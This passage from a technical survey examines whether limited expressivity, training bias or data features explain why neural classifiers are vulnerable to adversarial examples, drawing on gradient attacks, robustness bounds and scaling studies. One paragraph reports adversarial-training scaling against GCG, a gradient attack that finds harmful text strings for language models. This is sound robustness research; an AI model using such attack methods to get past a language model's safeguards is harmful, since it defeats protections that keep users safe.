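The designer of a constructed classifier can place the join well away from the data, but ordinary training only rewards correct labels on the training images. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a narrow network can fit a finite training set perfectly while a path connects regions that should be separate, so the training error does not reveal the connection. The experiments on circles and parallel squares show that trained networks often make errors just beside the data even when a much safer boundary is available, and the join may well pass through some of those places.

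The argument is also sound for tasks in which the natural inputs of B separate the pieces of A. This is most likely when the data fill the input space, as they might in a task with a few sensor readings. A network that monitors temperature and pressure could receive every combination of the two. If very low and very high temperatures both count as faults at any pressure, the normal readings form a strip that separates the two kinds of fault. A network with two hidden units per layer then has to misclassify some normal readings or miss one kind of fault. Adding a third unit, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend, is an easy improvement in this case.

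### Whether real classes are in separate pieces

Step 1 is uncertain for images. Nguyen and colleagues call it "rather unlikely" that the Bayes-optimal regions are connected, but they support this with artificial tasks, not measurements of real classes.

The true region for a class of objects may well be connected, even when the photographs in it look very different. A film could show one terrier walking out of the frame while another walks in, as the camera moves from a garden to a kitchen. Each frame would differ only slightly from the one before, and each would still show a terrier. If we can imagine such a film between any two photographs in the class, the true region is connected. This thought experiment is not a proof, since a few frames might show too little of either dog for "terrier" to be the most probable label.

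Classes that consist of everything outside some range are more likely to be disconnected. The rotated digits are an example, because rotating an image from one blue piece to the other always takes it through the red angles. Results on rotated digits may therefore not carry over to ordinary object categories.

Experiments on trained networks cannot settle the question, because the paths in these experiments pass through inputs with no clear true class. Swaminathan and Akgün, for instance, define their regions over all arrays of real numbers and note that the points on their surfaces need not be natural images or even have valid pixel values. To study the true regions, researchers would have to ask people to label the images along a path, or use a generator that produces only realistic images.

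### Whether disconnected regions would make a network robust

Keeping the true pieces of a class separate need not make a network much safer, which is evidence against forced connection being the main cause of adversarial examples. In the disc example, a classifier that outputs A where |x₁| is above 1.01 and B elsewhere has two separate regions for A, one around each natural input, and makes no errors on the data. But the point (1, 0) in B's disc is only 0.01 from the boundary. The same point is 1 from the boundary when A's region is the connected set outside radius 2.

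A wide network can form small, isolated pockets of A among the natural inputs of B, and any pocket close to a correctly classified input of B contains adversarial examples. A network that meets the conditions of the width theorem cannot form such pockets, but its connected region for A can still reach the same places through a thin strip. A natural input of B beside the strip is just as vulnerable as one beside a pocket.

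## Other arguments that too little expressivity makes classifiers vulnerable

A classifier with limited expressivity may also be unable to keep its boundary away from the data, however many pieces its regions have. A linear classifier has a flat boundary, for example, and in some tasks every flat boundary that separates the classes passes very close to natural inputs. Researchers have based several arguments on such limits, measuring expressivity by how far a classifier can depart from a linear function, by its number of parameters (the weights and constants that training adjusts), or by how much computation it performs.

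### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Take a linear classifier with the score F(x) = w·x + b, and let an attacker change each of the d input values by at most ε. This limits the largest single change (the max norm) instead of the Euclidean length used for margins. The best attack lowers an input by ε where its weight is positive and raises it by ε where its weight is negative. The score then falls by

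ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = εmd,

where m is the average size of a weight.

Suppose an MNIST classifier has 784 weights, each equal to 0.05 or −0.05, pixels range from 0 to 1, and ε is 0.25. The attack lowers the score by 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8. A score of 5 (a probability of 99.3 per cent) becomes −4.8 (less than 1 per cent). Random noise that adds or subtracts 0.25 at each pixel typically changes the score by only 0.25 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.35, because most of its effects cancel. When the weights are all the same size, the attack is √d times as effective as noise of the same size. With 150,528 inputs and weights of the same size, changing every value by one grey level out of 255 shifts the score by 29.5.

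High dimension alone does not make a linear classifier vulnerable, because the original score is also a sum over d inputs. If each input contributes am on average in favour of the correct class, the score is amd, and the attacker needs ε > a, however large d is. A linear classifier is therefore vulnerable when it relies on many inputs that each provide very little evidence.

Goodfellow and colleagues extended the argument to deep networks, which use activations such as ReLU partly because nearly linear functions are easier to train. Their fast gradient sign method changes each input value by ε in the direction that would raise the loss if the network were linear. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this single step raised a linear classifier's error rate to 99.9 per cent. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered digits with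 an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87 per cent at ε = 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a simple attack as evidence that the networks respond almost linearly.

A linear classifier that relies on weak evidence from many inputs is certain to be vulnerable. Near-linear behaviour makes a deep network likely to be vulnerable too, but the architecture does not force the network to behave that way. Goodfellow and colleagues stress that a deep network, unlike a linear function, can stay constant around each training point and still give different outputs at different points. When they trained a maxout network on adversarial examples and enlarged it from 240 to 1,600 units per layer, its error rate under the same attack fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate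 at 86 to 90 per cent. The improvement applies only to their one-step attack, so it is weak evidence about stronger attacks.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes the linear explanation as generally accepted. The main objection came from *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), which examined the cells (regions where the network is linear) along the line from an image to its adversarial version. If the network were linear around the image, both would lie in the same cell. Instead, the line crossed many cells, significantly more than a line in a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation.

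The result rules out exact linearity, but the number of cells does not show how much the slope changes between them. The sum εmd is still a good approximation if the gradients in successive cells are similar, which one could check by comparing the actual change in score with the change predicted from the gradient at the image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) provides some evidence of this kind, showing that adversarial perturbations align less with the gradient as they grow and that some even point against it. The linear account therefore seems most accurate for very small perturbations.

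### How well a family of classifiers can separate two classes

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, turned the idea of low flexibility into a bound. Suppose two classes are equally common, with average inputs μ₁ and μ₂, and a linear classifier separates them without errors. The margin of an input is |F(x)|/‖w‖. When we average over both classes, the constant b cancels, and the average margin ρ is half of w·(μ₁ − μ₂)/‖w‖. This is at most half the distance between μ₁ and μ₂. If b = 0, every input lies within a distance M of the origin and the classifier has an error rate R, the bound becomes

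ρ ≤ ½‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ + 2MR.

The second term is there because a classifier can be very robust without being accurate, for example by giving nearly every input the same label.

An accurate linear classifier must have a small average margin if the class averages are close together. The averages can be close even when the classes look very different, because the average of many varied photographs is a blur whatever they show.

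Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard illustrate this with small images that contain a vertical line in one class and a horizontal line in the other. Line pixels have the value 1 and the rest are 0, but a small amount a is then added to every pixel in the vertical class and subtracted from every pixel in the horizontal class. Without this difference in brightness, no linear classifier could separate the classes, because the average of all the vertical-line images would equal the average of all the horizontal-line images. A linear classifier that makes no errors therefore has to rely on brightness, and its average margin is at most a√d. For images of 2 by 2 pixels with a = 0.05, this is 0.1.

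A quadratic classifier can use the direction of the line. Let x₁ and x₂ be the pixels in the left column, from top to bottom, and x₃ and x₄ those in the right column. The score in their example is

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄ = (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃).

Each factor is the difference between two diagonally opposite pixels, so *a* cancels. Both factors have the same sign for a vertical line and opposite signs for a horizontal one. To change the label, an attacker has to make one of the differences zero, which takes a perturbation of length 1/√2, or about 0.71. The quadratic classifier is therefore about seven times as robust as the best linear one, although neither makes any errors.

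They also prove a bound for quadratic scores of the form xᵀAx, where A has both positive and negative eigenvalues. Let C₁ and C₂ be the matrices of the average products xᵢxⱼ in each class, and let K ≥ 1 limit the ratio between the sizes of A's largest positive and largest negative eigenvalues. For equally common classes,

ρ ≤ 2√(½K‖C₁ − C₂‖∗ + 2M²KR),

where ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. (The paper prints M instead of M², which makes no difference when M = 1.) Two classes with the same average can have quite different matrices C, so this limit is often much higher than the linear one. For the 2 by 2 bars it is about 2.2, three times what the example achieves.

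Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard then trained support vector machines on two tasks, with images scaled to length 1. A support vector machine is a standard classifier whose flexibility depends on the chosen kernel. A radial basis function (RBF) kernel compares an input with training images by distance, and a narrower kernel makes the classifier more flexible. The table gives test errors and estimated average margins.

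| Classifier | Digits 4 and 5: error | Digits 4 and 5: margin | Aeroplanes and cars: error | Aeroplanes and cars: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, wide | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, narrow | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

On the digits, the most flexible classifier has a margin four times that of the linear one. On the photographs, flexibility makes little difference to the margin, and every margin is far below 0.39, the average distance to the nearest image of the other class.

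The main weakness of the argument is that the bound is only an upper limit, and more flexible classifiers fall far short of it. With K = 1 and no errors, the limit for quadratic classifiers is 1.4 on the digits and 0.87 on the photographs, about 7 and 29 times the margins in the table. Limited expressivity, as the bound measures it, therefore can't explain why the quadratic classifier of photographs is so easy to attack. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard acknowledge that a better training method might help as much as a more flexible family of classifiers.

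They have no bound for neural networks, but they did run experiments. On CIFAR-10 they trained convolutional networks with one, two and three hidden layers, stopping early where necessary so that all had an error rate of about 35 per cent. Robustness rose markedly from one layer to two, but hardly at all from two to three. Widening a one-layer network by adding feature maps had almost no effect. On ImageNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 were equally easy to attack, with average margins of about 0.3 per cent of the length of the image.

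### Robust classification may need a more complex function

The images of bars contain a weak feature that a simple classifier can use and a stronger one that it can't. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, used the same idea to show that robust classification can require a more complex function than accurate classification. He assumed that robust image classifiers exist, since people seem to classify images robustly. He set aside two other possible reasons why training fails to find them, too little data and too little computation.

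In Nakkiran's first example, the label y is 1 or −1, and each of d inputs independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. The product of each input and y averages only 0.02 (the paper prints 0.01). With 100,000 inputs, their sum averages 2,000 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of about 316, so its sign is almost always correct. But an attacker who can change each input by 0.5 can shift the sum by 50,000. Nakkiran proves that under this attack, every linear classifier's error rate stays above a fixed positive level, however many inputs there are. Rounding each input to 1 or −1 before adding them completely removes the attack's effect.

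This robust classifier does not need disconnected regions. One hidden layer of steep sigmoid units, one per input, can do the rounding. This network is no wider than its input and meets the conditions of the single-layer version of Nguyen and colleagues' theorem, so its regions are connected.

Rounding adds only a little complexity, so Nakkiran gives a second example where the gap in complexity between ordinary and robust classifiers is exponential. The input is a random string z of n bits and one small number that reveals the label. The label is g(z), where g is so irregular that no program can predict it much better than chance without taking time exponential in n. An ordinary classifier reads the small number and makes no errors. An attacker can erase that number with a tiny change, so a robust classifier has to compute g(z) from the bits.

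In both tasks, a classifier that is too simple is certain to be vulnerable. Nakkiran's examples prove that limited complexity can cause vulnerability, and that it can cause a trade-off between robustness and accuracy that the task itself does not require. But the tasks are artificial, and Nakkiran describes the second as "unlikely to appear in Nature", so the examples don't show that either effect occurs with photographs.

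The best-known experimental support came earlier, from Mądry and colleagues in 2017. They used adversarial training, with perturbations chosen to raise the loss as much as possible. They found these perturbations with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the gradient-sign step many times and brings the input back within the allowed distance after each step. They argued that a robust boundary can be much more complicated than one that only separates the data points, because it has to avoid a small box around each training image.

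Mądry and colleagues tested this by training networks of increasing size against PGD. The best networks correctly classified more than 89 per cent of MNIST digits and 46 per cent of CIFAR-10 images under the team's strongest attacks. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) estimates from the published MNIST results that accuracy under attack jumps from about 10 to about 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters, and reaches about 95 per cent at 3 million.

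A network that gives every digit the same label has an accuracy of 10 per cent. The smallest networks trained against PGD did no better, so they failed to learn the task rather than becoming accurate but vulnerable. This suggests that it can be hard to make a small network both accurate and robust, but weights that achieve both might exist even if training failed to find them.

Other early experiments disagreed about the effect of size:

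- *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) compared networks from half to twice a standard size. With adversarial training, larger networks were consistently more robust to one-step attacks, and usually to repeated ones. Without it, an intermediate size was best.
- *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tested networks that label every pixel of a picture. One with 1.5 megabytes of parameters was about as vulnerable as one with 512.6.
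- *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that wider networks resisted gradient-based attacks better, but not the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack. It attributes the apparent gain to smaller gradients.

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in how the experiments trained their networks and how strongly they attacked them. A larger network can represent a more complicated robust boundary, but ordinary training does little to produce one, so size should matter most with adversarial training. A network can also look robust to a weak attack when its gradients have only become harder for that attack to use.

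### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke measured capacity by the number of parameters. Their result concerns a function's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a distance. If this constant is L, moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most Lr. So if a classifier outputs 1 for an input and its boundary is at 0, the input is at least 1/L from the boundary.

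Take n independent training points in d dimensions with labels between −1 and 1, and a family of functions with p parameters. The theorem assumes the following:

- The labels are noisy. Even given the input, they have an average variance σ² greater than zero.
- The parameters are not extremely large, and a small change in them makes only a limited change in the function.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. This means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes values close to its average on almost all inputs, more and more tightly as d grows. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere are an example.

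With high probability, every function in the family whose mean squared training error is below σ² by at least γ then has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

(γ/σ)√(nd/p),

ignoring constants and logarithms.

The proof estimates the chance that a function fits random labels. By isoperimetry, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L can't be near 1 on a sizeable share of inputs and near −1 on another sizeable share. If each label is 1 or −1 at random, the chance that the function fits all n labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/L²). This chance is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

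MNIST has n = 60,000 training images and d = 784. For a network with one million parameters, ignoring constants, the formula gives

√(60,000 × 784 / 1,000,000) = √47.04 ≈ 6.9.

In the theorem's units, where inputs are typically about 1 apart, a Lipschitz constant of 6.9 guarantees a margin of only about 0.15 around an input with output 1. To bring the formula's value down to 1, the network needs about 47 million parameters, or d parameters per training image.

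Bubeck and Sellke also show that n(d + 1) parameters are enough. They place a smooth bump around each training point, with a height equal to that point's label, and add the bumps together. The only parameters are the points' coordinates and labels. With fewer parameters, one can first project the points onto p/n dimensions (about 17 for MNIST and a million parameters). The same construction then has a Lipschitz constant close to the lower bound.

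The calculation for MNIST shows how the quantities scale, but it is not a proven bound for the data set. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives a version of the law with explicit constants. This version multiplies the square root by γ/512, so 6.9 becomes at most 0.014. It also requires nγ² to be at least 4,096 ln(16/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For MNIST and δ = 0.05, γ would have to be at least 0.63. But γ can't exceed the variance from label noise, which is only about 0.08 if labels are wrong 2 per cent of the time, so the requirement would not be met.

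Isoperimetry is less restrictive than it may seem. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves related results without it, and Bubeck and Sellke's theorem also holds for data on some curved surfaces, with the surface's own dimension in place of d. The most important objection is that the Lipschitz constant measures a function's steepest change anywhere, and a function can be very steep in a few rare places but nearly flat around most natural inputs. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the data with an exponentially small average squared gradient. Under their assumptions, having too few parameters guarantees a large Lipschitz constant but not adversarial examples near most inputs. It does make vulnerability harder to avoid, because the network can no longer rely on a small Lipschitz constant to guarantee robustness.

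Bubeck and Sellke point out that the law also does not apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level, before the network fits the noise, and that experiments on early stopping support this. They show that training a small network to imitate a large one does not avoid the law unless the large network is exponentially large.

In a discussion they call highly speculative, they compare the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues. If the digits have an effective dimension of 15 to 150, nd is about 1 to 10 million. In the experiments, robust accuracy rose as the networks grew from 200,000 to 3 million parameters. For ImageNet, they suggest that robust networks might need 10 to 100 billion parameters; robustly trained networks at the time had 100 million to 1 billion.

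The ImageNet figure depends heavily on the effective dimension, which they assume is about a hundredth of the number of pixel values. They also cite an estimate of about 40. With 14 million images, nd would then be 560 million, and there were already networks with that many parameters. They caution that such estimates may be too low for this purpose, because data confined to a smaller surface behave as if they had more dimensions.

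### Network size and robustness on new data

The law of robustness is about fitting training data. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, asked how large a ReLU network must be to resist attacks on new inputs as well. They show that for N training points in d dimensions, with well-separated classes, about Nd parameters are enough to classify every training point correctly under attack, and at least about √(Nd) are necessary in the worst case. For MNIST, these figures are 47 million and 7,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

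On new data, the size needed can be exponential in d, even when a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly. The proof uses a grid of points in d − 1 of the coordinates.

1. Place K points along each axis, spaced at least 2ε apart, which gives K^(d−1) grid positions.
2. Give each position an arbitrary label.
3. Set the last coordinate slightly above ½ for one label and slightly below ½ for the other.

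An ordinary classifier only has to check whether the last coordinate is above ½. The points can be as close as we like to the plane where that coordinate equals ½, so an attacker can move any of them onto it. A robust classifier therefore has to encode the label of each grid position.

A robust classifier exists, since the points are well separated along the other coordinates, but it has to store an arbitrary table of labels. Li, Jin and colleagues count how many different labellings a network with a given number of parameters can produce, and find that for some tables the network needs at least on the order of (2ε)^(−(d−1)/6) parameters, which is about 10^91 when ε = 0.1 and d = 784. With fewer parameters, its error rate under attack stays above a positive constant. The same reasoning applies to other types of model whose capacity to produce labellings grows only polynomially with their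 number of parameters.

The last coordinate plays the same role as the small number in Nakkiran's second example, and the proof has the same weakness. It shows that vulnerability is certain for some labellings of the grid, but the difficult labellings are essentially random. Small changes to a photograph rarely alter its true class so irregularly. Li, Jin and colleagues conjecture that limited expressive power causes the gap between training and test robustness in practice, but they have not measured how complicated a robust boundary between real classes needs to be.

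They also consider data on a k-dimensional surface, where the exponent depends mainly on k instead of d. The lower bound on the number of parameters is then on the order of (2ε√(d/k))^(−k/2). They cite an estimate that MNIST has about 10 dimensions. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives fewer than 6,000 parameters, and with ε = 0.1 it gives less than one. If that estimate is right, this bound does not explain why ordinary networks are vulnerable on MNIST.

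Their matching upper bound, also exponential in k, is only partly reassuring because it covers only perturbations that stay on the surface, and Stutz and colleagues found that adversarial examples usually leave the surface.

*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) connects this work to ordinary training. Fitting a data set robustly may take a much more complex network than fitting it accurately, so training favours simple features that are easy to fit and neglects complex, robust ones. The paper proves that if perturbations make the data harder to fit, the network may have low robust accuracy on new inputs. Vulnerability may therefore result from limited expressivity, but it also depends on which features training favours.

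### What recent scaling studies find

If having too few parameters were the main cause of vulnerability, adding parameters should be the most effective remedy. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) measured how the robust accuracy of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks depends on network size, data and computation, and used these trends to choose the best network size for a given amount of computation. The table compares two of the resulting networks with the previous record holder under AutoAttack.

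| Network | Parameters | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous record, WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | about 70.6% | not compared |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | 71.59% | 93.11% |
| WideResNet-94-16, trained on 500 million samples | larger | 73.71% | 93.68% |

With the same training computation, the network with 79 million parameters did better than the earlier one with 267 million. All the fitted trends indicate that the earlier network was too large for the computation used to train it. At this scale, the amount and use of training therefore mattered more than the range of functions the network could represent. The result also conflicts with a simple reading of the law of robustness, under which the smaller network should have the larger minimum Lipschitz constant.

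The record network still misclassifies about a quarter of images when they are attacked, compared with 6 per cent otherwise. It was achieved by scaling up both the network and its training, but the gap remains large. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that greater width, greater depth and more unlabelled data have all made image networks more robust, but that studies of scaling in vision conclude that scale alone is not a full solution. It adds that experiments with a fixed attack can be misleading, because many attacks succeed more often with more computation.

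A stronger claim for size comes from *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Across many image models, it finds that the average attack success rate, in per cent, follows

141.18 − 13.39 log₁₀(number of parameters).

A tenfold increase in size thus lowers the rate by about 13 percentage points. The rate is nearly 50 per cent for ResNet-50 and below 15 per cent for DINOv2-G, the largest model. The paper suggests that capacity may matter more than the training method.

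But this average covers random perturbations, geometric masks and existing sets of corrupted or unusual images. None of these involves searching for the worst small change to a particular image, so the trend is weak evidence about adversarial examples in the sense used here. The formula also reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters, so it can't hold indefinitely.

The newest measurements concern language models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much computation adversarial training takes to reduce the success rate of GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for harmful strings of text, to 10 per cent or less. The computation needed grew with model size to a power between 0.55 and 0.66, depending on which sizes the fit included, so a model ten times as large needed about 3.5 to 4.6 times as much. After training against a weaker attack that inserts random tokens, no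 model reached the 10 per cent target.

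## Vulnerability that limited expressivity does not explain

An architecture determines which classifiers a network can represent, and training selects one of them. If a different training method makes the same architecture more robust, the architecture could already represent the more robust classifier, so something other than limited expressivity must explain why the earlier network was more vulnerable.

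### One architecture, two kinds of training

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, compared ordinary training with adversarial training. The table gives percentage accuracy on four data sets, including a version of ImageNet with fewer classes. The attack is PGD with 10 steps, and the limit is the most it can change any input value, where input values range from 0 to 1.

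| Data set and limit | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attack | Adversarial training, attack on training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.2 | 59.8 | 99.3 | 97.2 | 99.9 |
| SVHN, 0.031 | 95.9 | 2.7 | 91.7 | 54.2 | 79.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 93.8 | 0.0 | 83.5 | 43.5 | 93.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet, 0.005 | 93.5 | 7.9 | 90.3 | 82.3 | 90.5 |

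The MNIST row is the clearest case. The same small convolutional network became far more robust without losing accuracy, so its expressivity did not force it to be vulnerable after ordinary training. Paiton and colleagues found a similar contrast in margins and curvature between otherwise identical networks.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 10 points, and the network still misclassified more than half of the test images under attack. Most of these errors came from a failure to generalise to new images rather than an inability to represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust. The network classified 93.5 per cent of its training images correctly under attack, so it could keep its boundary away from nearly all of them.

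Dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced this failure without expanding the set of functions the network can represent. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, dropout raised accuracy under attack from 48.6 to 52.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 58.1 to 63.2 per cent on SVHN. These experiments show that ordinary training leaves networks much less robust than networks of their size can be, but they do not refute the conjecture of Li, Jin and colleagues that robustness on new images requires a much larger network.

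### Room between the classes

A classifier can guarantee robustness to changes of up to ε only if the classes are at least 2ε apart. Yang and colleagues measured the smallest max-norm distance between images of different classes.

| Data set | Usual limit ε | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
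| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is larger than 2ε. For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, the figures leave out a few duplicate images with conflicting labels and a few very noisy ones.

They then proved that if the classes are separated, a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Their classifier gives each input the label of the nearest possible example from any class. This is the nearest-neighbour rule with unlimited examples, so the earlier argument applies. If the classes are at least 2r apart, no change shorter than r can alter a correct label.

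The theorem requires separation between all possible inputs of each class, whereas the measurements cover only the images in the data sets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they expect close pairs to be rare because the test images contained none. The max norm also makes separation easy. A distance of 0.212 means that two CIFAR-10 images differ by 54 grey levels out of 255 in at least one colour value, which a slight shift of a sharp edge can produce. Apart from near-duplicates, images with different labels would probably be about as far apart if someone had assigned the labels at random. The measurements therefore rule out one reason for vulnerability, that the classes in these data sets are too close together, but they are little help in judging how hard a robust classifier is to find.

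A classifier can exist mathematically even if a given network cannot represent it. To show that neural networks can represent accurate and robust classifiers, Yang and colleagues constructed such networks for some of the data sets. A network that applied the nearest-neighbour rule directly would need to store the training images, which takes about 154 million numbers for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. This is the number of images times the dimension of each image, the same product that appears in Bubeck and Sellke's law.

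A network may also be able to represent a robust classifier that training cannot find from the available data. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) proves that no learning algorithm limited to a polynomial number of examples can robustly learn every target. Yang and colleagues cite a linear task from Schmidt and co-authors in which robustness requires more examples than accuracy, and a task from Bubeck and co-authors in which it requires much more computation. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also finds the difficulty in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

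### Training that prefers a fragile network

Gradient training can converge to a vulnerable network even when a robust one fits the same data. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained to separate two classes. Earlier proofs had shown that adversarial examples exist in networks with random weights, which training changes.

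Their explanation begins with a simple data set of d training inputs, where input i has the value √d in position i and 0 everywhere else. Half the inputs are labeled +1 and half −1. Two networks, each with d hidden units, classify these inputs. Each network computes a score by adding the outputs of the units that belong to positive inputs and subtracting the others, and the sign of the score gives the predicted label.

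- In the robust network, unit j outputs max{2x_j/√d − 1, 0}.
- In the fragile network, unit j outputs max{x_j/√d, 0}.

Both networks score every training input as 1 or −1, with the correct sign. In the robust network, only one unit is active on each training input. An attacker has to move the input by at least √d/2 to deactivate that unit or activate another, so with d = 784 every margin is at least 14.

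In the fragile network, the other units are exactly at their thresholds. An attacker can add 2/√d to each of the d/2 positions that belong to the opposite class. Each change is small, but together they cancel the score. This perturbation has length √2, or about 1.4, however large d is.

The fragile network has smaller weights, and training favours small weights. Vardi and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once a ReLU network of this kind fits the training data well enough, gradient flow on the cross-entropy loss drives the direction of its weight vector θ towards a solution of the first-order conditions for this problem:

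minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training input xᵢ,

where yᵢ is the label and N is the network's score. The literature calls this "margin maximisation", but it maximises the scores relative to the size of the weights, and the distance from an input to the boundary can be small at the solution.

The general theorem covers m training inputs of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to each other. It requires that m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the size of the largest inner product between two of them, and that each class makes up at least a fixed share of the data. Under these conditions, an attacker can change the label of every training input by adding or subtracting a single vector with a length of order √(d/m), whatever the network's width. A robust network, with margins of order √d, exists whenever the hidden layer has at least m units.

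Since m is at most about a third of d, this robust network can be much narrower than its input. By the result of Beise and colleagues, every piece of its decision regions is then unbounded, yet its margins are within a constant factor of the best possible. For these data, a narrow network's limited expressivity does not prevent robustness, and training still produces a fragile network when units are added.

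In experiments with d random training inputs, the size of the perturbation needed was almost the same for widths from 100 to 8,000. The result also seems to hold for larger data sets than the theorem allows. With up to d^1.5 inputs, a single perturbation much shorter than √d changed the labels of at least 92 per cent of the training set. But Vardi and colleagues trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, much lower than is usual for an ordinary classifier, and they measured robustness only on training inputs.

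*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the theorem to new inputs. The data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length √d, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. With about k training examples, up to logarithmic factors, gradient flow reaches a network that classifies new inputs correctly. But a single perturbation of length order √(d/k) then changes the label of almost every new input, again at any width. Changing the labels given by a robust network with one unit per cluster requires perturbations longer than √d/8.

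The trained network behaves much like a linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of the cluster centres, each given the sign of its class. Such a classifier is sensitive to a change in the direction of any centre, so an attacker can combine small steps along all k of them. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same weakness, but here it arises because the training method tends towards this kind of solution. The perturbation depends only on the data, so it works on every network that gradient flow could reach, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. When the clusters are tight, a nearest-neighbour classifier generalises just as well and resists perturbations of order √d.

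Both theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of training, on data much simpler than photographs. They prove that gradient training can cause vulnerability, but not that it is the cause in image networks.

### Changing the activation or the labels

Min and Vidal (2024) argue in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* that a different activation reverses this preference. In their version of the task, the K cluster centres are perpendicular and have length 1. They conjecture that the units of a ReLU network learn the average direction of each class, and they show that the resulting classifier fails against perturbations slightly longer than 1/√K. With a suitable activation, a classifier whose units each point at one cluster resists perturbations of length up to √2/2, half the distance between two centres. For K = 100, the two limits are 0.1 and 0.71.

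The new activation raises the ReLU output to a power p and divides it by the length of the unit's weight vector to the power p − 1. For an input of length 1, this multiplies the ReLU output by cos^(p−1) of the angle between the input and the weights. Suppose a class has 50 clusters. A unit of length 1 that points in their average direction responds to each centre with about 0.14 under ReLU, but only 0.003 under the new activation with p = 3. A unit of length 1 that points at one centre responds to that centre with 1 under either activation. The new activation therefore favours units that specialise in one cluster. The robustness of the two classifiers is proved, but the claim that training produces them is partly a conjecture supported by experiments.

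In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved the conjecture about ReLU for a similar setting. They analysed gradient descent that starts from small random weights, runs for a finite number of steps and trains only the hidden layer. Each unit's weights approached an average of cluster centres in nearly equal proportions, and the network was vulnerable to perturbations of order √(d/k).

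They also showed that more detailed labels can remove the problem. If a ReLU network with one hidden layer is trained to predict the cluster instead of the class, its units learn the centres of individual clusters, and the classifier built from it has margins of order √d. In their experiments, finer labels made networks more robust even with ordinary training. In practice, someone has to supply those labels, and the clusters within a class of photographs may not be obvious.

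### Predictive but fragile features

The data can also encourage vulnerability. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well on natural inputs but that small perturbations can disrupt. A simple example is the slight difference in brightness between the images of vertical and horizontal bars in the previous section. Ilyas and colleagues report that such features are widespread in standard data sets.

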